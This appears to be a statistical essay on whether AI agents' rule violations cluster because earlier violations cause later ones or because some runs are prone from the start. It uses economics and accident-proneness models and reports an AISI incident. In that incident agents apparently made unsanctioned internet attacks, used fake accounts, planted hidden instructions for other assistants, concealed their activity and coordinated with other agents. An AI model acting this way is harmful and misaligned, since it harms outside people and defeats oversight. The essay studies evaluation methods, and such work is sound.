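# True and spurious state dependence when AI agents' rule violations cluster in the same runs

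## Two explanations for violations that cluster in the same runs

An AI agent is a language model that works through a task in many steps, each time acting with a tool such as a web browser or command line and reading the result before it acts again. The same agent behaves differently from one run of a task to the next, so evaluators run it many times and search the logs for steps that broke a rule. Often most runs have no violations and a few have several. One possible explanation is that a violation makes further violations in the same run more likely, which economists call true state dependence. Another is that some runs were more prone to violations from the outset, because of their prompt, chance in sampling or an early misreading of the task, and the first violation is only a sign of this. Economists call this spurious state dependence. Past violations predict future ones in both cases.

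### The AISI incident of July 2026

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, was comparing two cyber ranges, which are simulated networks where an agent has to solve a security challenge. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), the comparison took 122 runs with seven models, and in 10 of those runs an agent took unsanctioned action on the live internet, directed at real people and organisations. AISI catalogued 19 such actions and found no resulting harm. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them in its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in one of its 35 runs. The 17 actions therefore fell in nine Mythos 5 runs, and the remaining five models had no catalogued actions in their 44 runs.

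If the 19 actions were spread at random over the 122 runs, about 18 runs would contain at least one on average, but only 10 did. Part of that gap arises because 17 of the actions occurred in the 43 runs of one model, Mythos 5. If those 17 were spread at random over the 43 runs, they would appear in about 14 of them, but they appeared in nine, so some clustering remains among runs of the same model. The comparison is rough because AISI describes the 19 actions as a few connected behaviours, not as separate incidents, and grouping connected actions together would show less clustering.

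A difference in prompts could produce such a pattern without any violation affecting another. AISI found that in a number of runs, a misconfigured prompt wrongly implied that the challenge had no solution within the intended scope. An agent given that prompt has a reason to look outside the scope throughout the run, so its violations would accumulate even if earlier ones had no effect on later ones. But agents also overstepped in some runs where they had the instructions they needed to solve the task as intended, so the prompt cannot be the whole explanation. Estimating how much it explains would require knowing how common the misconfigured prompt was in both the 112 clean runs and the 10 with violations.

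AISI says that open internet access, a hard task, and the lack of a specific instruction against using the internet to deceive people also contributed. The developers' filters against misuse were off too. In Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*, Melanie Mitchell, a professor at the Santa Fe Institute, attributes the violations mainly to conditions like these: "You ask an AI system to hack, and it hacks." Such conditions may well explain why any violations occurred, but they do much less to explain the clustering, since a condition that all 122 runs shared cannot by itself explain why 10 of them differed from the rest.

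Other parts of the account look more like true state dependence. AISI traces most of the 19 actions to a single sustained line of activity by an agent running on Mythos 5. When someone publicly challenged one of its contributions, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless, and it would have had nothing to edit if it had not already acted. Still, a sustained line of activity is weak evidence on its own. An agent that settled on a plan before its first violation and then carried it out would produce a similar record. The plan would then be the common cause of every action in it, and blocking the first action might only have led the agent to pursue the plan another way.

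The runs were also not fully independent of one another. One agent left public messages offering to collaborate with other agents on the same challenge, with instructions for reusing what it had left behind, and later agents found and used that material. The material was part of the situation in which a later run started, but across the whole evaluation, a violation in one run had raised the chance of violations in others. An analyst who treats the 122 runs as independent will miss this effect and attribute the resulting violations to whatever else the affected runs had in common.

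### Terms

A run is one execution of an agent on one task, from the first prompt to the end. A step is one action the agent takes in a run, such as a tool call, together with the reply it gets. A violation is a step that breaks a rule the agent was bound by, such as deleting a file that the user had declared off limits. A step that is merely wrong, such as adding up a column incorrectly, is an error.

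The analyst has to say which rules count. AISI had not specifically told its agents to avoid deceiving people on the open internet, so some of the 19 actions may not have violated the prompt. But they were outside the scope of the test, and GitHub, the code-hosting platform where part of the activity took place, confirmed that some of it violated its terms of service.

The hazard is the probability of a violation at a given step, given what has happened so far in the run. Write V_t = 1 if step t is a violation and V_t = 0 if it is clean, and let u stand for everything lasting about the run that bears on its violations. The hazard at step t is then

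h_t = P(V_t = 1 | V_1, …, V_{t−1}, u).

Much of u consists of starting conditions, the things in place before the first possible violation: the model, the prompt, the task, the environment and the agent's first reading of the task. Some of these are easy to record; for example, an analyst of the AISI runs knows which model was running in each. An early misreading, in reasoning that nobody has examined, is harder to recover. Unobserved heterogeneity means lasting differences in hazard between runs that the analyst has not measured.

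True state dependence means that an earlier violation itself changes the hazard of later ones, so h_t depends on the earlier V's even with u held fixed. The economist James Heckman, whose terms these are, defines it by comparing two otherwise identical individuals, only one of whom has experienced the event. If they go on to behave differently, the experience had a genuine effect (Heckman (1981), in *Heterogeneity and State Dependence*). Under purely spurious state dependence, h_t does not depend on the earlier V's once u is known. But the analyst does not know u and can only use the log to estimate P(V_t = 1 | V_1, …, V_{t−1}), which is an average over runs with different values of u. Earlier violations shift that average because they are evidence about that run's u. Both kinds of dependence can operate in the same set of runs.

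### An example in which violations have no effect

Suppose that a violation has no effect on later steps. One run in ten has a hazard of 0.30 at every step, perhaps because of a misleading prompt, and the other nine have a hazard of 0.01. The log does not show which runs have the higher hazard. In 1,000 runs, the expected numbers at the first two steps are as follows.

| | Prone runs (hazard 0.30) | Other runs (hazard 0.01) | All runs |
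|---|---|---|---|
| Number of runs | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |
| Violation at step 1 | 30 | 9 | 39 |
| Violation at step 1 and again at step 2 | 9 | 0.09 | 9.09 |
| Clean at step 1 | 70 | 891 | 961 |
| Clean at step 1, violation at step 2 | 21 | 8.91 | 29.91 |

An analyst sees only the last column. Of the 39 runs with a violation at step 1, 9.09 have another at step 2, or 23.3%. Of the 961 runs without a violation at step 1, 29.91 have one at step 2, or 3.1%. The first rate is seven and a half times the second, even though the example is constructed so that a violation at step 1 has no effect on step 2.

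The difference comes from the mix of runs. Prone runs make up 10% of the total, but 77% of the runs that violate at step 1 and only 7% of those that do not. Among runs that violate at both steps 1 and 2, 99% are prone, and the violation rate at step 3 is 29.7%. The logged violation rate therefore rises from 3.9% at the start to 23.3% after one violation and 29.7% after two, which a reader could easily mistake for escalation even though no run's hazard has changed.

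A short formula gives the size of the illusion. If each run has its own constant hazard p, the probability of a violation at step 2 after one at step 1 is the average of p² divided by the average of p, which equals

mean(p) + variance(p) / mean(p).

The mean is 0.039 and the variance is about 0.0076, so the second term adds 0.194 and brings the total to 0.233. Any spread in the hazards makes the second term positive. When violations are rare on average, the mean in the denominator is small, so even a modest spread can produce a large apparent effect.

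The last column of the table would be the same for 1,000 runs that are all alike, each with a hazard of 0.039 at step 1 and, at step 2, a hazard of 0.233 after a violation or 0.031 after a clean step. In these runs, the difference in hazard at step 2 is caused entirely by what happened at step 1. Only an intervention can distinguish this case from the two-type case. If an experimenter forced a violation at step 1 in all 1,000 runs of each kind, about 39 of the two-type runs would commit another at step 2, the same number as without the intervention, compared with about 233 of the runs that are all alike.

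### From factory accidents to Heckman's urns

Statisticians studied this problem long before AI agents existed. In *An Inquiry into the Nature of Frequency Distributions Representative of Multiple Happenings*, Greenwood and Yule (1920) asked whether households with several cases of a disease, or factory workers with several accidents, were especially prone to them or merely unlucky. Among women who spent five weeks making six-inch shells, 447 had no accidents and 26 had three or more. If all the women had faced the same chance of an accident, about eight would be expected to have three or more.

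Greenwood and Yule described two ways that people's chances of an event could come to differ. The event itself might change a person's later liability, as catching an infectious disease can. Or people might differ in liability from the beginning, with each person's liability staying constant. They expected that "in reality both factors would be involved", and they worked out the mathematics of each. The equations for a liability that changes with every accident were so laborious that Greenwood and Yule apologised for the form of the solution. Assuming unequal but constant liabilities led to a formula that was easy to fit from the mean and spread of the counts.

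That ease of use may have helped make constant liabilities the standard assumption. By the time Bates and Neyman published *Contributions to the Theory of Accident Proneness* (1952), it was customary to assume that each person has an individual accident rate that changes only slightly over the years. Employers tried to keep people with a record of accidents out of hazardous jobs, and there were attempts to adjust insurance premiums to past claims. Neither practice depends much on the assumption being true. An insurer who only needs to predict next year's accidents can use last year's, whether accidents change a person's later risk or only reflect a risk that was already there.

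Feller (1943), in *On a General Class of "Contagious" Distributions*, placed the Greenwood–Yule model in one family with distributions due to George Pólya and Jerzy Neyman. Pólya's model assumed that each case raises the probability of further cases. Statisticians came to call this "true" contagion, and to call it "false" contagion when the population is merely mixed. According to Coly, Yao and colleagues (2016), in *Distributions to model overdispersed count data*, Feller pointed out that both assumptions lead to the same distribution, so counts alone cannot show which process produced them.

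The second part of the accident study, Bates and Neyman's *True or False Contagion* (1952), compared a model in which each person's accident rate stays constant with a version of Pólya's model, in which the chance of an accident depends on how many the person has already had and on the length of exposure, which Bates and Neyman took as a measure of experience. According to Heckman, they showed that telling the two explanations apart requires each individual's history, after earlier writers had tried to do it with totals and failed. For an agent, that history is the ordered log of a run.

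Economists had a more pressing reason to care because they wanted to change the outcome as well as predict it. People who have been unemployed are more likely to be unemployed again. Edmund Phelps argued in 1972 that people lose work experience while unemployed, so a policy that temporarily reduces unemployment also lowers it in the long run. Cripps and Tarling assumed in 1974 that people simply differ in their propensity to be out of work and that being unemployed doesn't change that propensity, in which case a short-term policy has no long-term effect. Heckman used this dispute to show why the distinction matters, and built a model general enough to allow for both views.

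A genuine effect of the past can also take several forms. In *Does Unemployment Cause Future Unemployment?*, Heckman and Borjas (1980) examined four: dependence on a person's current state, the number of earlier spells, the length of the current spell, and the lengths of earlier spells. The same forms are possible for agents. For example, the hazard of a violation might rise with the number of past violations, or it might be high only while a stretch of rule-breaking is under way.

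Heckman introduces the subject with urn schemes. At every trial, each person draws a ball from their own urn, and a red ball means that the event happens. The schemes apply directly to AI agents if runs replace people and violations replace events.

In the simplest scheme, all urns have the same contents and every ball goes back after the draw, so past draws don't help predict future ones. If the urns have different shares of red balls but each urn's contents stay fixed, past draws do help, because they help identify which urn the balls are coming from. The two-type example is a scheme of this second kind, in which one urn out of ten has 30 red balls in a hundred and the others have one in a hundred.

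In the urn model of true state dependence, everyone starts with an identical urn. Drawing a red ball adds more red balls to that person's urn, while drawing a black ball adds nothing. Heckman mentions two variants. In one, the next black ball removes all the red balls added during the current streak, so the effect ends with the streak. In the other, only the first red ball of a streak adds anything, as with a fixed cost that people pay once on entering the labour force. If an agent fit this second variant, the first breach in a streak would raise its hazard, and later breaches in that streak would raise it no further.

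In one more scheme, the urns start out identical, and after each draw, whatever its colour, a random portion of the balls is exchanged for others from a larger urn. The draws don't affect the contents, but they still predict later draws, though less well as the trials get further apart. Something similar would happen in a run where a tool starts failing at step 20 and the hazard stays high for the next dozen steps because the permitted route no longer works. Violations would cluster in those steps, and an analyst who allowed only for permanent differences between runs would be inclined to conclude that earlier violations caused later ones.

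To show how the mistake arises in data, Heckman writes down a simple regression. Let d(i, t) be 1 if person i works in period t and 0 otherwise. Then

d(i, t) = φ(i) + δ Σ d(i, t′) + U(i, t),

where the sum runs over all earlier periods t′, φ(i) is the person's own intercept, U(i, t) is chance, and δ is the effect of past work on present work. If the analyst pools everybody and fits one common intercept, the differences in φ end up in the error term. They are correlated with past work, so the estimate of δ comes out too high. In the two-type example, a pooled regression of step 2 on step 1 would give a δ of about 0.20 (23.3% minus 3.1%) when the true value is zero.

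Heckman studied the employment of married women. For women past the childbearing years, he found that past employment affected present employment, even after a very general allowance for unmeasured differences. For younger women the effect was weak. Unmeasured differences were important in both groups, and methods that controlled for them improperly "dramatically" overstated the effect of past work. These differences also faded with time, much like the differences between urns with random exchange, whereas earlier studies had assumed a permanent component for each person. A wrong assumption about how the differences change over time also distorts the estimate of state dependence, so an analysis has to allow for the right form of heterogeneity.

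Researchers still dispute how well observational data can separate the two explanations. After reviewing the history of the idea in *Individual Heterogeneity and State Dependence*, Nerlove (2014) reached what the abstract calls a "disturbing conclusion": economists cannot separate the effect of past experience from other unobserved heterogeneity without ad hoc assumptions that have no economic content. The findings on married women partly support this, because the estimated effect depended on the assumptions made about unmeasured differences. Economists cannot rerun a person's working life, but an evaluator can restart the same agent from the same prompt, or change what happened at step 1 and let the run continue. To that extent, the problem is more tractable for agents than for workers.

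## Stating the causal question and the decision it serves

People differ in how prone they are to accidents for reasons such as eyesight, temper and sleep, which a statistician can rarely list in full. The list is shorter for an AI agent because its language model's weights, the numbers learned in training, stay fixed during a run. The agent's next step therefore depends on its context (the text the model receives as input) and on the files and services it acts on. If one run is more prone to violations than another, the difference must lie in one of these or in the computers and software that run the model.

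### What can carry a run's past forward

*On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) describes how everything the model writes, and every result it gets back, becomes part of the context for its next step. Models usually pick each token (a word or part of a word) partly at random, and a number called the seed determines the random draws. An unlucky draw at step 2 can affect step 12 only through text it produced that is still in the context, or through an action it led to that changed the environment.

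A small early difference between runs can still lead to a large difference later. Bjarnason and colleagues collected 60,000 runs of coding agents on a standard set of software bugs, and found that runs on the same task typically diverged within the first 1% of their text. In one pair, the agents' reasoning was identical for 93 tokens, after which one wrote "Let me search" and the other "Let me check". The first agent searched a single file and put its patch in the wrong place, while the second searched the whole directory and fixed the bug. The example shows how two runs with the same prompt could come to differ before either has broken a rule, though one pair cannot show that the wording caused the difference, and a bad patch is an error, not a violation.

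The candidate carriers differ in whether an earlier violation can change them and whether a restart removes them.

| Carrier | Can an earlier violation change it? | Does a restart from the same prompt remove it? |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt and task | No | No |
| Early reading of the rule | No, if the agent formed it before any violation was possible | Yes, the agent reads the rule afresh |
| Record of the violation | Yes | Yes |
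| Changed world | Yes | Only if the operator also resets the environment |
| Hidden reasoning kept in the context | Yes | Yes |
| Server or model version | No | Only if the new run gets a different one |

The prompt can have a very large effect. *Unfinished-Bench* (2026) compares agents that received the same rule either from the user or in a document in their environment. In one of its two test conditions, gpt-oss-120b broke the rule in 12.9% of tasks when it came from the user and in 64.9% when it came from the document. For Gemma 4 31B the figures were 1.5% and 66.0%, and all 12 models broke the rule more often when it came from the document.

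The record is the history the agent receives, and the world is the state of the files, databases and services that its actions changed. Deleting a file alters both, since the command stays in the record and the file is gone from the folder. Experimenters can separate the two by altering only one.

The world can also change for reasons unrelated to violations. In *Computation, Not Memory* (2026), agents handled files while announcements changed which ones were locked. In the main conditions, no agent broke the rule about locked files before the first announced change. After that, agents that acted without written reasoning broke it more and more often, while agents that reasoned first seldom did. The announcements kept changing the task, so this apparent escalation might have occurred even if no violation influenced another. However, the agents could also lock and unlock files themselves,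 so their own commands affected some of what they faced later.

An agent's reasoning can help prevent violations, but it can also carry the influence of earlier steps into later ones. Some systems keep a model's earlier reasoning in its context, and others drop it after each step. If a system keeps the reasoning but the log omits it, an excuse the agent wrote at step 4 could influence step 9 without the analyst seeing it. If the system drops the reasoning, it can affect later steps only through the messages and actions that followed from it.

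Differences between servers are the easiest to overlook. Bjarnason and colleagues found that runs still diverged at temperature zero, which in theory removes randomness, because rounding, hardware and the grouping of requests vary. These variations probably act like extra sampling randomness. A change of model version halfway through an evaluation is more serious because it could give all later runs a different hazard. Zhao (2026), in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*, notes that shared caches, request routing and snapshots of retrieved documents can also link outcomes, and recommends that evaluators log conversation order, resets and the state of the service.

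### Early misreadings and the cut-off

Suppose a user tells an agent not to touch the archive, and the agent decides at step 1 that this means only the top-level folder. It then deletes files from subfolders at steps 5, 9 and 14. All three violations follow from the misreading, and blocking the first would not have prevented the others. The misreading acts like a starting condition, except that the agent sampled it during the run. In another run from the same prompt, the agent might read the rule correctly, so comparing only runs with identical prompts doesn't control for the misreading.

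Some evidence suggests that runs tend to diverge early. In *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (2026), 60% of first divergences came within the first two steps, and ambiguous task wording affected consistency more than the choice of model did. However, the timing varies a lot between models. *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (2026) reports divergence by step 2 in about half of the tasks for a Llama model, but in only 4–6% for Claude and GPT-5. Agreement at step 2 was also little better than chance at predicting whether the final answer would be correct. So early divergence is not in itself a sign of a lasting difference between runs, and neither study measured rule violations.

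The analyst should decide where the start of the run ends before looking at the violations. A workable rule is to end it just before the first step at which the task's design makes a violation possible, such as the step at which the agent first has access to the archive. Everything in the context and the environment before that step counts as a starting condition. Each run's first violation is a poor cut-off because clean runs don't have one, and because it would tend to come later in runs with a low hazard, so the analyst would treat more of the history as "the start" in the safer runs.

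An agent may misread a rule in the same step in which it breaks it. If it reasons at step 5 that the rule allows deleting subfolders and then deletes one, that reasoning may influence later steps whether or not the deletion goes through. Whether to treat the reasoning as part of the violation or as part of the history before it depends on what an operator could do. A filter that blocks tool calls leaves the reasoning in the context, so it belongs to the history. If the operator can instead roll back the entire step, the reasoning is removed along with the deletion, and the comparison should change both.

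### The effect as a contrast of potential outcomes

Let h be the history before step t, including the record, the state of the world and the starting conditions. Let Y be the share of the next k steps that are violations. Write Y(1) for the value Y would take if step t were a violation, and Y(0) for its value if step t were clean. Statisticians call these potential outcomes, since only one of them happens in any given run. The effect of a violation at step t is

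E[Y(1) | h] − E[Y(0) | h],

where E is the average over the random draws that follow. Under purely spurious state dependence this is zero for every h. A log instead compares runs with different histories, which is why the earlier two-type example shows a gap of about 20 percentage points with no effect behind it.

*Nonparametric Inference on State Dependence in Unemployment* (Torgovitsky, 2019) defines state dependence in the same way and shows that, without further assumptions, employment histories can never rule out either that state dependence is absent or that it accounts for all of the observed persistence. Under the added assumption that the potential outcomes are stable over time, state dependence accounted for at least 30–40% of the persistence in unemployment over four months among American men with a high-school education.

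With an agent, an evaluator can restore the same history many times and continue from it both with and without the violation to estimate each average. Tian, Wang and colleagues (2026) came close to this design with small agents in *Correct Precedents Induce Policy Violations in On-Device LLM Agents*. They gave agents queues of ten requests, such as deleting files or approving refunds. The seventh request was off limits. The third was either an ordinary request or a look-alike, which carried the same kind of restriction as the seventh but came with notice that the restriction had been lifted, so acting on it was correct. The rest of the queue was the same. Nemotron-3.5-Lightning, the most affected of the 13 models, wrongly acted on the seventh request in 84 of 1,536 runs after an ordinary request and in 813 of 1,536 after a look-alike.

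This is an effect of an earlier correct decision. It shows that an agent's hazard can depend heavily on its own history even when that history contains no violation, but it does not show that violations lead to more violations. An analyst who recorded only violations would miss the trigger, and undoing every violation would not remove it.

The two queues differ in what the agent read as well as in what it did. To isolate the action, Tian and colleagues took runs in which the agent had acted on the look-alike and changed only that action in the record, to either skipping the item or asking the user about it. In a pooled test of seven models, all seven tended to copy the inserted action when they reached the restricted item. A step can be clean in more than one way, and a violation may have one effect compared with refusing and another compared with asking for permission, so the analyst should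 specify which alternative Y(0) refers to.

The analyst also has to say which histories the average covers. An operator who undoes violations intervenes only in runs where one has occurred, so the relevant average is over histories that led to a violation. An experimenter who forces violations into a random sample of runs would mostly place them in runs that were unlikely to have one. The effect in those runs could be larger or smaller, for instance if a careful agent tries to repair an apparent lapse.

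### Which part of the past matters

Three of the four kinds of state dependence that Heckman and Borjas examined have simple formulas for an agent's hazard, with the current spell being the stretch of steps since the last violation. Let a be the hazard in a run with no violations so far and b the size of the effect. The three are

- dependence on the last step: h_t = a + b·V_{t−1};
- dependence on the number of past violations: h_t = a + b·N_t, where N_t is the number before step t;
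- dependence on the time since the last violation: h_t = a + b·r^{d−1}, where d is the number of steps since that violation and r is between 0 and 1.

In the first version, the hazard returns to *a* after one step without a violation. In the second, each violation raises the hazard permanently. In the third, each violation raises the hazard, but the effect fades over time.

The correct precedents of Tian and colleagues fit none of these well. Nemotron-3.5-Lightning's violation rate was 6% with no precedent, 54% with one immediately before the restricted item, 63% with four, and 59% with one eight items earlier. The effect seems to appear after a single precedent and shows little sign of growing with repetition or fading over eight items. Each rate comes from only 96 runs, but further tests on six models also found little difference between one precedent and four. Actual violations may follow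 a different pattern.

Choosing the wrong form of state dependence can make a model's predictions inaccurate. In *The Specification of Dynamic Discrete-Time Two-State Panel Data Models*, Gørgens and Hyslop (2019) tracked whether 5,248 people were poor in each of 20 years. A model that used only the previous year's state predicted that 70 of them would be poor in all 20 years, but 149 were. A model that also used the time spent in the current state, and allowed for more flexible differences between people, predicted 136.

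Differences between runs are easy to mistake for dependence on time. Heckman (2023) proves in *Multistate Duration Models* that unmeasured differences bias the estimated hazard towards falling over time, because the most prone individuals experience the event first and leave the group still waiting. In the two-type example, the hazard of a first violation is 3.9% at step 1 and 1.1% after ten clean steps. Each run's hazard is constant, but the average falls because the prone runs have dropped out of the comparison. An analyst who missed this might conclude that agents settle into good behaviour.

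A hazard can also drift within a run without responding to violations. Aghazadeh Chakherlou, Khastgir and colleagues (2026), in *Modeling Memory-Dependent Reliability of LLMs*, had Claude and GPT models answer long series of benchmark questions in single conversations. They studied ordinary errors rather than rule violations, and fitted a model in which a hidden condition changes over time and determines the chance of a correct answer. Allowing several hidden conditions improved predictions for Claude on reasoning and for GPT on coding. The fitted condition changes with the same probabilities whether the last answer was right or wrong, so in the model all the clustering comes from the condition and none from the errors themselves. A good fit therefore shows that outcomes are linked over time, but not that one failure caused another.

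### Halting, undoing and restarting

The value of knowing the cause depends on what the operator can do about it. World A and World B are two imaginary populations of 20-step runs. World A is the two-type mixture from before, in which a tenth of runs have a hazard of 0.30 throughout and the rest have 0.01. In World B, every run has a hazard of 0.015 until its first violation and 0.20 at every step after it. Both worlds average about 0.78 violations per run, and their logs look similar. A violation at step 1 is followed by another at step 2 in 23% of cases in World A and 20% in World B.

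Assume a monitor catches every violation as soon as it happens. Halting ends the run there. Undoing replaces the step with a clean one, in both the record and the world, and lets the run continue. An undone violation still counts in the table, since it may have done harm that nobody can reverse, such as exposing private data. Restarting ends the run, resets everything and tries the task once more from the beginning, then halts for good if there is another violation. Assume for now that in World A the prompt makes a run prone to violations.

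| Policy | Violations per task, World A | Violations per task, World B | Tasks unfinished, World A | Tasks unfinished, World B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0% | 0% |
| Halt at the first violation | 0.26 | 0.26 | 26% | 26% |
| Undo each violation and continue | 0.78 | 0.30 | 0% | 0% |
| Restart once, same prompt | 0.39 | 0.33 | 13% | 7% |
| Restart once, new prompt | 0.33 | 0.33 | 7% | 7% |

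Halting a run at its first violation works equally well in both worlds. Each halted run contributes exactly one violation, so the average number of violations per run equals the share of runs that ever have one, which is 26% in both worlds. An operator willing to abandon about a quarter of the tasks therefore doesn't need to know which world they are in.

In World A, undoing a violation does not lower the hazard at later steps, because a prone run keeps its hazard of 0.30 whatever happened before. In World B, undoing each violation holds the hazard at 0.015 throughout, which gives 20 × 0.015 = 0.30 violations per run, provided that it also undoes whatever carries the effect. If the agent is reacting to the record, restoring a deleted file may not help while the deletion command remains in its context.

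The effect of a violation also depends on when it occurs. In World B, a violation at step 1 raises the expected number of later violations from 0.72 to 3.80, while one at step 19 raises it only from 0.015 to 0.20. The form of dependence matters even more. If the hazard of 0.20 applied only to the step right after a violation, World B would average 0.36 violations per run instead of 0.78, and undoing them would prevent only 0.06 violations per run. An operator could therefore find convincing evidence of true state dependence and still gain little by acting on it.

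The risk of restarting a halted run depends on whether the prompt carries the proneness. In World A, 38% of halted runs are prone, compared with 10% of all runs. A second attempt therefore has a 49% chance of a violation with the same prompt and a 26% chance with a new prompt drawn from the same pool. In World B the chance is 26% either way. In World A, a prone run has only a 0.0008 probability of completing 20 clean steps, so an operator who kept retrying a prone prompt until it produced a clean run would need about 1,250 attempts on average, nearly all of them containing a violation.

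If an early misreading of the rule makes runs prone to violations, and every run from the same prompt has the same one-in-ten chance of it, a restart gives the agent a new chance to read the rule correctly. Restarting from the same prompt therefore works as well as using a new one. Resuming from a point after the misreading would not help, because the misreading would still be in the context.

Tian and colleagues' data suggest that much of the difference in violation risk can come from the task and so persist across restarts. After a look-alike, Qwen3.5-4B wrongly acted on the restricted item in 30% of runs. If every restricted item had the same 30% chance, asking about the same item in ten fresh sessions would lead to at least one violation 97% of the time. The estimate from repeated runs on the same items was 43%, and two direct measurements on new items gave 45% and 48%. The items must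 therefore have differed widely, with the agent almost never acting on some and often acting on others. A fresh session clears the context of the previous attempt, but an item that the agent mishandled once is likely to be one it mishandles often.

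## What violation counts can and cannot show

The simplest summary of an evaluation is the number of violations in each run. These counts can show whether violations cluster and how strongly but, as Feller pointed out, not why. In one well-known case, even the full ordered log of every run cannot show why they cluster.

### Counting the runs with at least one violation

Suppose that every run has the same rate of violations and that no violation affects another. The count in each run then roughly follows a Poisson distribution, in which a run that averages m violations has none with probability e^(−m). Among R such runs, the expected number with at least one violation is

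R × (1 − e^(−m)).

The earlier estimates of about 18 and 14 runs for the AISI evaluation come from this formula.

| | Runs | Actions | Mean per run | Expected runs with an action | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All seven models | 122 | 19 | 0.156 | 17.6 | 10 |
| Mythos 5 only | 43 | 17 | 0.395 | 14.0 | 9 |

Part of the clustering in the first row comes from mixing models that break rules at very different rates. In simulated security challenges that AISI built after the incident, Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outside party in 60% of runs, Opus 4.8 in 8% and Opus 5.5 in none (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*).

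The second row avoids that problem, and Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) also reports nine Mythos 5 runs with unsanctioned actions. If 17 independent actions were spread at random over 43 runs, they would fall in nine or fewer runs about once in 2,800 tries. Chance is therefore a poor explanation for the clustering, provided the 17 actions were independent.

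The 17 actions were not all independent decisions. Järviniemi and colleagues describe one attack, within a single run, that included a malicious code change, several fake accounts that pressed the maintainer to approve it, and hidden instructions aimed at other people's coding assistants. If seven of the 17 actions only carried out plans that other actions had begun, ten independent decisions remain. Ten decisions scattered at random over 43 runs would fall in 9.0 different runs on average, which matches the nine that AISI found. In that case, the counts would give no evidence that decisions to break the rules cluster. Seven is plausible, because one run could contain as many as nine of the 17 actions and still leave one for each of the other eight runs.

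A follow-up experiment supports the idea of a single plan. Järviniemi and colleagues restarted the run just before the malicious code change, using a summary of its history and a simulator to supply the tool results. Mythos 5 continued the attack in every sample, even after 16 edits to the summary suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person outside the test. When they also added a section with instructions not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 samples. The agent's behavior was apparently hard to change by then, though the experiment does not show whether an earlier violation had caused it.

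The simulated challenges raise a similar problem about what to count as one violation. Agents there typically moved through five stages, from investigating an outside target to trying to deliver malicious code to it. An evaluator who counted every out-of-scope stage as a violation would find clustering wherever some agents completed every stage and others never started. It is safer to decide what counts as one violation before reading the logs, and to report the result both for individual actions and for whole plans.

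The Poisson calculation also assumes that agents had the same opportunity to break rules in every run. AISI used two cyber ranges and stopped all runs within an hour of its security alert, so some runs may have had a harder task or less time. Some agents also reused what earlier agents had left behind. This may have spread actions over more runs, which would hide clustering within runs, but it also makes the figure of one in 2,800 less trustworthy.

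### Overdispersion and the beta-binomial model

Statisticians call counts overdispersed when they vary more than independent events at a common rate would. A Poisson distribution has a variance equal to its mean, so a ratio of variance to mean well above 1 indicates overdispersion. For the 43 Mythos 5 runs, the totals put the ratio between 1.6 and 5.0. It would be lowest if eight runs had two actions and one run had one, and highest if one run had nine actions and eight had one each. Since AISI attributes most of the actions to one sustained line of activity, the true ratio is probably closer to 5.0.

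The ratio is enough to detect clustering. To say how much one step predicts another, the analyst also needs the number of steps in each run, which the beta-binomial model uses. It gives each run its own constant hazard p and assumes that p varies between runs according to a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves on the interval from 0 to 1 with two parameters, α and β. The average hazard is

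μ = α / (α + β),

and the count X in a run of n steps has variance

Var(X) = n μ(1 − μ) [1 + (n − 1)ρ], where ρ = 1 / (α + β + 1).

The factor in square brackets is how much clustering inflates the ordinary binomial variance. Here ρ is the intra-run correlation, the correlation between any two steps of the same run. For yes-or-no outcomes with a constant average rate, ρ equals the violation rate after a violation minus the violation rate after a clean step. In the earlier two-type example, those rates were 23.3% and 3.1%, so ρ was 0.20 even though no violation affected later steps.

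If α = 1 and β = 9, the average hazard is 0.10 and ρ is 1/11, or about 0.09. A run of 20 steps then averages two violations, the same as if every run had a hazard of 0.10. But 31% of runs have no violations, compared with 12% under a shared hazard, and 8% have six or more, compared with 1%. A correlation between two steps that looks small can therefore produce obvious clustering over a whole run.

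Correlation within a run also reduces the information in the data. With this ρ, 20 steps from one run are about as informative about the average hazard as seven steps from seven different runs. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) shows how badly ignoring such correlation can distort an analysis when language models judge the same items repeatedly. On the benchmark VerifyBench, a binomial model that treated the judgments as independent gave intervals about twelve times narrower than those from a beta-binomial model. The binomial intervals contained the true rate of false acceptances in none of 21 settings, while the beta-binomial intervals contained it in 19. Correlated mistakes can also affect violation counts if a language model labels the steps. A monitor that misapplies a rule may flag the same harmless step whenever it recurs in a run,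 and its flags will then cluster even if the agent broke no rule.

The analyst also has to distinguish clustering by task from clustering by run. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (2025) uses a related measure, the intraclass correlation, for the share of the variance in agents' results that comes from differences between tasks. The rest comes from inconsistency on the same task. If steps from two separate runs of a task are as strongly correlated as two steps within one run, the task explains the clustering without any cause inside the run. If steps within a run are more strongly correlated, something particular to the run adds to the clustering, but that could be an early misreading as easily as an earlier violation.

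### Two processes with identical logs

The beta-binomial model assumes that a violation does not affect the chance of further violations. A good fit does not support this assumption, because a process in which every violation raises that chance fits the counts exactly as well.

Imagine that each run has its own urn with 1 red ball and 9 white ones. At every step the agent draws a ball at random, and red means a violation. The ball goes back with one more of the same colour. This is the strict form of Pólya's urn, and it differs from the version Heckman uses for true state dependence, in which only red draws add anything. After k violations in n steps the urn holds 1 + k red balls out of 10 + n, so the hazard at the next step is

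(1 + k) / (10 + n).

The probability of a violation starts at 0.100. It rises to 2/11, or 0.182, after one violation and falls to 1/11, or 0.091, after one clean step. This is pure true state dependence, because all the runs start out the same and only their own past steps make them differ later.

The mixture gives the same violation rates at step 2 as the urns. Each run has a constant hazard p, drawn from a Beta(1, 9) distribution with density 9(1 − p)⁸, and nothing that happens in the run can change it. The average of p is 0.100, and the average of p² is 1/55. Among runs with a violation at step 1, the rate at step 2 is the average of p² divided by the average of p, which is 0.182. Among runs with a clean first step, it is (0.100 − 1/55) / 0.900, which is 0.091.

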